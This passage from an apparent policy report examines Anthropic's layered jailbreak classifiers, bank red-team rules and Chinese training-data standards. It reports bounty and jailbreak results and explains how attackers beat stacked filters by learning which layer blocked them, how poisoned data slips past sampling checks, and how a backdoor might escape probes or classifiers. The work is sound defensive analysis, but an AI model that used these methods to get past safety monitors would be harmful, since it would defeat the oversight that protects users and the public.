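They also have little say over whom else Mercor serves. In November 2026 The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor planned to open an Asian office and seek more customers there, including Chinese developers. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reported that the founders of Scale AI and another supplier, Micro1, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that it was helping those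 clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics are competitors with an interest in the dispute, but their complaint points to a real risk. A contract can forbid a supplier to resell one customer's data, but it is much harder to stop the supplier from using what it has learned about which tasks improve a model.

Developers can avoid some of this dependence when a program can check the answers. In one stage of Apertus's training, the system compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran the model's code against tests, so those tasks needed no human ratings. Xu and colleagues list about half of the 349,300 tasks in that stage as in-house work. The method is less useful for legal advice or medical judgement, where no program can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. Mercor is also preparing for this change. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds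 simulated software environments where models can practise tasks. Developers that need fewer human ratings may therefore end up buying the environments from the same supplier.

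## Layered safeguards in practice: Anthropic's classifiers

Even a model trained on carefully chosen text can give dangerous help, because ordinary chemistry and biology papers contain much of what a weapon-maker needs to know. Developers add several safeguards to the finished model so that an attack has to get past more than one. Anthropic has published detailed trials of its own safeguards, which give some idea of how much protection they provide and what their drawbacks are.

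### The layers around a deployed model

Suppose a user asks Claude how to make a nerve agent. An input classifier screens the request and can block it. If the request gets through, Claude may still refuse because of its training. If Claude starts to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears and can stop the response.

Two slower layers work across many conversations. With account monitoring, the developer looks for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and can investigate or ban them. With rapid repair, the developer changes the safeguards soon after someone finds a way past them.

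Account monitoring finds real misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic (2026) published cases it had found between December 2025 and August 2026. They included attempts by unnamed people to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO. The published cases don't show how many others the company missed.

### How written rules become a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains these filters. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics in ordinary language. For example, the one for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of school chemistry.

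A version of Claude without refusal training then writes thousands of requests on these topics, with harmful and harmless answers. The team removes accidental refusals and adds variety by translating the examples, rewording them and imitating known jailbreaks. It also adds ordinary harmless conversations, which it buys from contractors.

Finally, the team trains language models on the labelled examples. The input classifier evaluates the whole request. The output classifier estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

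Including examples generated from the list of permitted topics improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40 percent, probably because the classifiers learned the boundary between permitted and prohibited topics more precisely. Written rules also make the system easy to extend, since staff can add a topic and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

### The trials of 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards.

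The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for a useful commercial product.

Sharma and colleagues used the results to estimate how much partial answers would help someone carry out a process with 50 steps. They assumed that each step succeeds 95 percent of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50 percent of the time with half the detail. Their best tester's results suggested full detail on 60 percent of steps and half detail on the rest, which gives an average of 77 percent per step. The chances of completing all 50 steps are then:

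- without safeguards: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7 percent
- with safeguards: 0.77⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0002 percent

The difference is more than 30,000-fold, assuming that one failed step ends the project. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real person could often notice the mistake and ask again.

The team then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time against Claude with refusal training alone, and 4.4 percent of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers stopped about 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is a large improvement, but the test did not include human attackers, who would revise prompts that failed.

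The new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance. The new version also added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed by running a sample of prompts from the bounty against increasingly protected versions of Claude.

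| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because testers had often reworded their questions until they no longer asked for anything dangerous. Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the unprotected model. It would probably do better against ordinary users, who have not spent weeks looking for a way around it.

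In February 2025 Anthropic opened a protected version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end. One found a universal jailbreak, and another found one that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

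Anthropic pointed out that an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the challenge tested the filters without rapid repair. The full set of layers might have held out longer, although real attackers are not limited to a week.

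### The cheaper version of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next design. Testers had found four more universal jailbreaks against the old one, after an average of 27 hours of work. One weakness was that the output classifier did not receive the request, so it sometimes missed answers that were harmful only in context. The team replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. The single classifier worked better but cost 50 percent more to run.

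To reduce the computation required, the team added a probe that reads Claude's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations Claude has already made. It checks all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to the larger classifier. The system then combines both scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

The table compares the designs. In it, a "serious weakness" means an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

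| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Testers' queries | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds only about 1 percent to the cost of running a model, and refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The 87 percent figure overstates the improvement, because Anthropic's own version of the old design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. Compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third.

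The evidence that the final design is harder to break is also weaker than it looks. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12 percent chance of turning up no more than one. The tests also differed in their questions, payments and Claude versions.

Participants found no universal jailbreak of the final design in about 1,736 hours. They had not found one in the two-stage design without the probe either, but experts working outside the bounty found one with considerable effort and automated tools. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that outside testers have since found ways past the safeguards on newer Claude models too.

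A successful jailbreak can still make the model less useful. Two attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent in one case and 49.0 percent in the other. This loss is not a reliable safeguard, though, because the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks left models about as accurate as unprotected ones.

### How the chances combine

The case for several layers rests on multiplication. If three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

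0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that 5 percent of attacks get past every layer for a shared reason, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. The total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent.

This is roughly fifty times worse. A fourth layer of the same quality would barely help, because nearly all successful attacks now come from the shared cause. Halving the share of attacks with that cause would nearly halve the number that succeed.

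A single cause can make several safeguards fail. If the constitution omits a dangerous topic, every classifier trained from it is likely to miss that topic. Safeguards may also depend on the same software. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting switched off the biological-weapons classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. It also switched off the logs that would have revealed the problem. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms.

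Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. The low number of remaining conversations is reassuring about what happened, but the classifiers and the logs had failed together for eleven months.

There is some evidence that different kinds of classifiers fail in less similar ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores matched an external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external ones. But all of them learned from examples based on the same rules, so their failures are unlikely to be fully independent.

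The two-stage design also provides less layering than it would if both classifiers checked every exchange. The larger classifier sees only what the probe forwards, so an attack that scores low enough on the probe never reaches it. Anthropic reduces this risk by making the probe very sensitive, so that it forwards about 110 exchanges for each one the system finally refuses.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each try has a 0.1 percent chance and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

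1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

Account monitoring helps most here. If the developer bans an account after 20 tries, each account has about a 2 percent chance of success, and the attacker needs 50 accounts to make the same 1,000 tries.

An attacker who learns which layer blocked an attempt can succeed in far fewer tries. With three independent layers that each miss 10 percent of attempts, an attacker who changes everything at random needs about 1,000 tries on average. One who can solve the layers separately, keeping what worked against the first while working on the second, needs about 10 tries for each, or 30 in total. In practice, a change that gets past one layer often fails at another, so the true number is probably between the two.

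This information is hard to hide completely. An answer that stops halfway shows that the request got past the input check. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the product tells the user that it has passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Honest users have good reason to want this notice. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic changed its practice of silently downgrading some requests.

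### What the layers cost

Each added filter that can block a request by itself reduces the share of missed attacks but increases false refusals. If three independent filters each wrongly block 0.1 percent of harmless requests, together they block about 0.3 percent.

These refusals are also unevenly distributed, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. The practical 2025 version wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26 percent of those in a test for advanced students. In real conversations about chemistry, it blocked 3.4 percent of requests in addition to the 3.6 percent that Claude itself refused. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes but cost more to run.

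The same problem appeared when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Silicon Canals reported that the model's safeguards sent routine questions about mitochondria, vaccines and cancer to the weaker model. One of Anthropic's product heads told Fortune (2026) that the company had expected to block some harmless requests at first. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. In August, Anthropic said it had rewritten the biology rules with more detailed exceptions and retrained the classifier to flag far fewer harmless requests.

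Fixing a safeguard quickly can make false refusals more common. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide a working exploit. This prompted the American export controls of June 2026. By the start of July, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the company admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said that whatever still got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

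A fast repair process also depends on the developer reading reports and acting on them. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a security researcher's complaint that a jailbreak still worked and that the company did not answer emails about it. This is one person's account.

Anthropic's output classifier checks an answer while it appears, so some harmful text can reach the user before the classifier stops it. In the 2025 tests on generated prompts, this happened in 1.17 percent of attempts. Checking the complete answer before showing any of it would avoid this, but users would have to wait longer.

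Adding layers also adds software that can fail. During the first bounty, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found the error. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such bugs can make even a perfect classifier useless.

Good test results can also create false confidence. Anthropic published its best classifier results in January 2026, while the biological-weapons classifiers were still off on the contractors' platforms. The results were correct, but they described a protected product and could not reveal that protection was missing elsewhere in the company. An auditor would need to check both how well the classifiers work and where they run.

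The developer can also adjust a classifier at any time. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, points out that this can change Fable 5's scores on ability tests run with the safeguards on, and that scores without them describe a model the public cannot use.

### Which layers help against a backdoor

These layers mainly protect against users who ask for dangerous help. A backdoor learned from poisoned data is a different problem, because the fault is inside the model and the user may be the victim. Chen and colleagues therefore place data cleaning and provenance tracking early in a model's life, and filters on requests and answers after its release, when it is in use.

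How well the later layers work against a backdoor depends on what the backdoor does. The table compares two of the backdoors that researchers have planted. One makes a model obey harmful requests, which in the table are about weapons, and the other makes a coding agent run an attacker's program when it sees an ordinary file path. The assessments are inferences from how each layer works, since Anthropic's trials did not include backdoors.

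| Layer | Model obeys weapons requests | Agent runs an attacker's program |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Little help, because the training examples lack the trigger | Little help, for the same reason |
| Input classifier | Likely to help, because the request is still about weapons | Little help, because the request looks normal |
| Output classifier | Likely to help, because the answer is visibly harmful | Helps only if its rules cover suspicious commands |
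| Account monitoring | Some help against a user who keeps trying | Little help, because the user has done nothing wrong |
| Rapid repair | Helps once someone discovers the trigger | Helps once someone discovers the trigger |

Neither classifier would help much against a backdoor that inserts subtle security flaws into code or slants the model's opinions, because each answer could look acceptable. A probe might detect unusual internal activity, but Anthropic trained its probe to recognise weapons content, not backdoors. The probe also reads the activity of the model the attacker has altered, so the backdoor might change the signals the probe relies on.

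The classifiers could have the same backdoor as the model they protect. Sharma and colleagues got the best results when they built classifiers from a pretrained Claude model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. If the developer pretrained a classifier and the model it protects on the same poisoned text, both might respond to the trigger. Nobody has published a test of this, and training a model as a classifier might weaken the backdoor.

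A developer could reduce this risk by building at least one classifier from a model trained on different data. For most developers, that would mean using another company's model and trusting training data they usually cannot inspect.

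## Compulsory red teaming of banks as a precedent

Banks also rely on several layers of protection. In Britain and the EU, financial regulators make the most important firms hire attackers to try to get past these layers. The attacks target live systems, and most of the staff don't know about them. Britain has run such tests since 2014, so there is some evidence of what compulsory red teaming achieves.

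### From CBEST to DORA

The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly run the British scheme, CBEST. They can request a test as part of their regular supervision or after an incident, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participants. A firm can also volunteer. In either case, the firm hires two accredited companies, one to work out who might attack it and how, and the other to carry out the attack. The regulators then supervise the firm's work to fix the weaknesses found.

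A European framework, TIBER-EU, followed in 2018. Firms completed more than 100 tests under it before the EU made such testing compulsory, according to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unsigned online guide from DORA TLPT. In its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank (ECB) describes the aim as a uniform standard for realistic red teaming on live systems.

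The compulsory version is part of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA calls it "threat-led penetration testing", but it is red teaming of a whole organisation, including its staff, whereas an ordinary penetration test often examines a single system. The ECB revised its TIBER-EU framework to match DORA (*TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, ECB, 2025). According to Regulation Tomorrow, the ECB also oversees the tests of banks that EU law classes as significant.

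### One test, from selection to attestation

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Firms that must take part by default include systemically important banks, central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets), payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the largest trading venues and insurers. A regulator can exempt one of these firms if its risks do not justify a test, and can add other firms.

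After the regulator's notice, the firm has three months to submit a project plan and a code name for the test, and six months to propose the scope, which lists the critical functions the testers will attack, such as payments. The firm's board and the regulator must approve the scope. A small control team inside the firm runs the test. Other staff learn about it only if there is a compelling reason and the regulator's test managers agree, because defenders who expected an attack would be more alert than usual.

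An outside company then spends about four weeks studying the firm as an attacker would. It identifies likely attackers and proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. One of these may involve a threat that does not exist yet, so the test could include a new kind of AI attack.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers break in by hacking or by deceiving staff, and then move through the network towards agreed targets. They report every week to the control team and the regulator. If they get stuck, the control team can give them information or access, so that the inner defences are tested even if the outer ones hold. If an employee notices the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret. The control team can suspend the test if the attack endangers the firm's services.

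The defenders learn about the test only when the attack is over. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the defenders must write their own report, and the two sides must replay their actions together. They also work through problems they could not test during the attack.

Once the regulator accepts both reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each flaw, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing. The regulator then issues an attestation, which confirms that the test followed the rules but does not certify that the firm is secure. The attestation allows regulators in other EU countries to accept the test.

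If a firm uses all the time allowed and the attack lasts the minimum 12 weeks, the stages add up to roughly

26 + 4 + 12 + 10 + 8 = 60 weeks.

This is nearly 14 months, and it leaves out the time the regulator needs to approve documents.

### Testers, suppliers and the three-year cycle

The text of DORA on EUR-Lex requires firms to repeat the test at least every three years, although a regulator can change the interval. Firms must also run ordinary tests every year on all systems that support critical functions.

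An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Between them, they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The testers also need insurance that covers their misconduct and negligence. In exceptional circumstances, a firm can hire people who don't meet these standards if it takes steps to reduce the extra risk.

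Many firms can use their own employees as testers if the regulator approves. The employees must have worked there for at least a year, and the research on likely attackers must come from outside the firm. Every third test must use external testers, so a firm on a three-year cycle could go nine years between tests by outsiders. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as in-house. Significant banks must always use external testers.

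Firms cannot avoid a test by outsourcing a critical function. When the scope includes a supplier, the firm must arrange for it to take part and remains responsible for compliance. If a test could harm the supplier's customers outside the financial sector, several financial firms can take part in a pooled test instead. The supplier hires the testers, and one of the firms directs the test.

### What the British tests keep finding

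The British regulators publish combined findings without naming the firms. In 13 assessments in 2025, testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025). Many of the weaknesses were basic, and most of them also appear in the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024).

| Weakness | Listed in 2024 | Listed in 2025 |
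|---|---|---|
| Unpatched or badly configured systems | Yes | Yes |
| Weak passwords, or passwords stored as plain text | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts with more access than they need | Yes | Yes |
| Networks with too few internal barriers | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring that misses attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who fall for deception | Yes | Yes |
| Important logins protected only by a password or another single check | Yes | No |
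| Failure to contain testers after detecting them | Yes | No |
| Poor encryption of stored data | No | Yes |
| Helpdesks that do not verify callers properly | No | Yes |

The problem is older than these two reports, since the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) had already stressed "again" the need for basic security.

Recurring weaknesses do not show that the tests are useless, because each report covers only the firms in the latest round, and a weakness can keep appearing even if every tested firm repairs its own systems. The best evidence of improvement would be a comparison of the same firms in successive tests, but the 2024 and 2025 reports do not include one. Two weaknesses left the list in 2025 and two others joined it, but this may only reflect which firms the regulators tested. Firms exceeded their targets for handling information about threats in 2025, according to their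 own assessments.

The regulators warn that quick repairs often fail to fix underlying causes, such as poor records of what equipment a firm owns. They want firms to check that each repair works in practice. They also encourage firms to change testing companies between assessments, and will question those that do not. Rowe, in *Bank of England on cyber defences*, reports the criticism that a CBEST test is a limited assessment of a firm at one moment.

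There is even less evidence about DORA, because some large firms may not finish their first test until January 2028. *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a compliance guide from one company, BAUER GROUP, gives this deadline and estimates that a test typically costs €150,000 to €500,000 and takes 9 to 14 months. The guide is a weak source for the cost, but even the higher figure would be small for a large bank. Repairs could easily cost more than the test. An attack on live systems can also accidentally interrupt services or destroy data.

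### Financial regulators' guidance on AI

Most of the British guidance from 2026 is about attackers who use AI. In May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms to prepare to fix large numbers of vulnerabilities and to consider AI-enabled defences. An FCA review in September reported that firms were getting better at finding flaws with AI, but it set no new rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). In November the PRA, the FCA and the Bank of England warned that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and an attack. The practices they recommended are not binding (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026).

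The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) states that frontier AI has made cyberattacks and operational failures a more prominent threat to financial stability. The Bank will include AI threats in its 2027 stress test of how firms cope with disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) is about firms' own AI systems. It gives examples of good and poor practice, some from AI Live Testing, a programme in which firms try out AI systems with the FCA's support.

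None of this guidance makes red teaming of a bank's AI models compulsory. DORA may already do so in some cases. Its articles on testing do not mention AI, but they require firms to identify all relevant computer systems behind their critical functions, including those run by suppliers. If a bank uses a language model to screen payments, testers could therefore try to manipulate the model. The developer supplying the model might have to take part, and several banks could test it together.

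### What carries over to AI developers

The regulator's power to approve the scope would be especially useful for AI, because under voluntary agreements a developer can decide what the testers see and can end the arrangement. A bank proposes the scope of its own test, but it cannot leave out its weakest critical system unless the regulator agrees.

The bank schemes also show how to separate public from secret information. Anyone can read how a DORA test works and which firms must take one, while the details of each firm's flaws stay confidential. The American framework for reviewing frontier models keeps even the procedure secret, though the experience with banks suggests this is unnecessary. Yearly summaries like the Bank of England's could warn all AI developers about common weaknesses without exposing any one company.

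Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer also decides what to fix and when. Compulsory repair would remove that discretion, and a regulator could check the developer's progress against a repair plan with dates and named staff.

Secret tests of live systems would also be a good way to test AI developers' monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards with account bans switched off, so it could not measure how quickly OpenAI would have stopped a real attacker. A secret test of the public product could measure this. Such a test might also have revealed that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms, if the regulator had included those platforms in the test.

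The three-year cycle is too slow for AI models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 less than a year later. Even a yearly audit, which Illinois has chosen for AI developers, can miss several releases. DORA has a more suitable rule for central counterparties and securities depositories, which must look for vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy any application that supports a critical function. An AI developer could likewise run a short test before each release and keep the 60-week procedure for things that change more slowly, such as its network, its staff's habits and its protection of model weights.

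Repairs are also harder to verify in an AI model than in a bank's systems. A bank can install a missing patch, and the testers can confirm that the old attack no longer works. Blocking one jailbreak may not stop a reworded version, and retraining the model can create new weaknesses. A plan that only listed the blocked attacks would therefore overstate progress. The regulator could instead ask how much longer an expert now needs to break the safeguards. Where no reliable repair exists, it could require the developer to limit what the model can do.

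Finally, few people would qualify as testers if an AI law copied DORA's experience requirements. To have five years' experience of attacking AI chatbots by the end of 2026, a manager would have had to start in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A regulator could accept experienced security testers who have worked with AI for a shorter time, and pair them with specialists in language models. CAISI needed both security and language-model skills for its attack on ChatGPT Agent.

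## China's numerical tests for training data and model answers

China regulates generative AI largely through numerical requirements. Its standard sets dozens of them, including how many training documents a developer must sample and how many dangerous questions a model must refuse. EU law, by contrast, specifies how a bank must run a red-team test but sets no passing score.

### Who must pass, and which standard applies

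China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued in July 2023, require a security assessment of public-facing services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The developer can assess its own service or hire an outside firm. The developer then submits the results when it files the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. If a company only builds an application on someone else's filed model, it registers with a local office instead.

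By 31 October 2026, developers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 663 filed services for December 2025, so the number nearly doubled in eleven months.

The first detailed standard for the assessment was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, from TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, links the document to Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which requires the assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard numbered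 GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the new standard as "recommended", so it is not binding by itself. However, according to its introduction, the standard supports filing and testing, and a developer that wants approval has little reason to ignore it.

### What changed in 2025

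Most of the numbers stayed the same, but many became less binding. The 2024 document made the sampling tests and refusal rates mandatory. The main text of the 2025 standard still limits prohibited content in a data source to 5 percent and requires at least 90 percent of the model's answers to be acceptable. Most of the other numbers moved to an appendix of methods "for reference", although a developer that misses them is still rated non-compliant under that appendix.

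| Subject | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in the model | No rule | Regular checks required |
| Models that run on phones and other devices | No rule | Separate rules |
| Another company's model | Must be on file with the regulator | No such rule |
| Material that China blocks online | Banned as training data | No such rule |
| Supply of chips and software | Developer must assess its security | No such rule |
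| AI that deceives people or copies itself, and help with malware or weapons | Developer must pay attention to these risks | No such rule |
| Users who keep entering prohibited content | Action after three entries in a row or five in a day | Developer sets the number |
| Developer's own assessment report | Three senior people sign | No such rule |

Some of these changes may matter little in practice. For example, the regulator still tells application providers to display the name and filing number of the model they use. The removal of the clause on weapons is more surprising, because governments and developers elsewhere put much of their testing effort into that risk. The current standard lists 31 risks, and none mentions biological or chemical weapons by name, although some of the broader categories could cover them.

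### The rules for training data

Before collecting training data from a web domain, data supplier or open dataset, a developer must sample the source at random. It may not collect from the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 listed risks. After collection, the developer must sample the data again and apply the same limit.

All the data must then go through filters before training. To test the filtered data, people check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software also checks at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable.

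The manual test measures common faults well. If 5 percent of a large dataset were prohibited content, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 200 prohibited items. The pass mark allows 160, and the chance of finding 160 or fewer is about 0.2 percent. A dataset with 3 percent prohibited content would almost certainly pass.

Developers must also record where their data came from. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), a companion standard on training data numbered GB/T 45652-2025, requires the web address of each page, a contract or licence for data from other organisations, and proof of permission for users' conversations. Developers who fine-tune on text from another AI service must record the provider, the version and the date. They may not collect pages whose owners have forbidden it, for instance through robots.txt.

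Both standards call for varied sources. The companion standard requires at least two for each type of data, and each source must supply at least 1 percent of that type. Read literally, this would limit a developer to 100 sources for all its Chinese text, which makes no sense for a web crawl that covers millions of domains. The drafters may have used "source" to mean broad groups, such as websites, outside organisations and users. A developer that uses foreign data must include a "reasonable" proportion of Chinese data in the same batch, but neither standard gives a figure.

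The Chinese rules therefore favour many checked sources over a few trusted ones. This makes a developer less dependent on any one supplier, but it also gives attackers more places to plant text. The 5 percent limit would hardly stop them. If a source supplied 1 million documents and 250 were poisoned, the poisoned share would be 0.025 percent, or 1/200 of the limit.

### Why a sample of 4,000 misses poisoned documents

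Suppose a developer has 100 million documents and an attacker has poisoned 250 of them, which was enough to plant a simple backdoor in experiments. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01, or 1 percent.

People would have to read about 1.2 million documents to have a 95 percent chance of coming across a poisoned one. They might not recognise it, and one bad item in 4,000 would be nowhere near enough to fail the dataset.

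The software check covers ten percent of the data, or 10 million documents, which would include about 25 of the poisoned ones. But it uses keywords and classifiers to look for prohibited content, and a page of technical prose with a hidden trigger may contain none. A larger sample would not help, because the software would still check only for prohibited content.

The training-data standard describes both poisoning attacks that make a model worse in general and those that cause errors on particular inputs. However, it only recommends that developers look for poisoned data, and its evaluation method makes this check optional.

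The main standard is stricter about the finished model, which developers must regularly inspect for backdoors, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no detection method. The assessor checks that the developer has a technical plan and has kept records of the inspections. Since the best detectors in the TrojAI competition were unreliable on unfamiliar models, these records are weak evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

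The records of origin are probably more useful, at least once someone has found a poisoned page. The companion standard also requires developers to keep training data in separate, labelled batches, which should help them find which training runs used that page.

### Checks on labelled examples

A third standard, GB/T 45674-2025, covers the people who write and rate fine-tuning examples. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025) lists data poisoning as one of the main risks of this work. It separates "functional" examples, which teach a model to do tasks, from "safety" examples, which teach it to respond safely to risky requests.

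Safety examples should make up at least 3 percent of the total, with at least 200 for each listed risk. A second person must approve every safety example, and if more than 5 percent fail the check, the developer must discard the batch. Safety here evidently includes scientific accuracy, since one example of a good answer explains why nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and the matching bad answer gives instructions for building one.

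For functional examples, the main standard requires only a manual spot check of each batch. An attacker who got a job as a contractor would therefore do better to poison these examples. Fine-tuning also takes fewer poisoned examples than pretraining. The standard's ordinary security rules, which require logs of each worker's actions and the removal of access when someone leaves, are a better defence against this attacker than sampling.

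### The questions a model must answer or refuse

The developer prepares three banks of test questions and should update them at least once a month. The table shows the minimum sizes and pass marks from the 2025 appendix.

| Questions | Size of bank | Number tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
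| That the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| That the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The limit on false refusals is sensible because without it a developer could pass by making the model refuse anything sensitive. But that question bank only has to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, along with gender, age, occupation and health. It can leave out chemistry and programming, where Anthropic's safeguards blocked many harmless requests. The sample is also small. A model that wrongly refused 15 of the 300 questions would just pass, but its true rate of false refusals could be between about 3 and 8 percent.

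The 90 percent pass mark gives every bad answer the same weight, so an ageist remark counts as much as help with a serious crime. Suppose the question bank has 2,000 questions, including 50 on each of four risks. A random test of 1,000 would include about 25 on each, and a model could fail all 100 and still pass if its other answers were acceptable.

Developers also write the questions themselves. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it does not require different questions for the final test. A model could therefore do well because developers had already used the same questions to improve it.

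The standard requires developers to monitor for malicious inputs, but it does not require anyone to keep changing an attack until it works, so its tests do not amount to red teaming as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute practises it. The 90 percent mark applies to the model's raw output, before any outside filter changes it. This tests the model's own training, but it cannot show how well the complete service would resist an attacker.

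### Security and censorship in the same score

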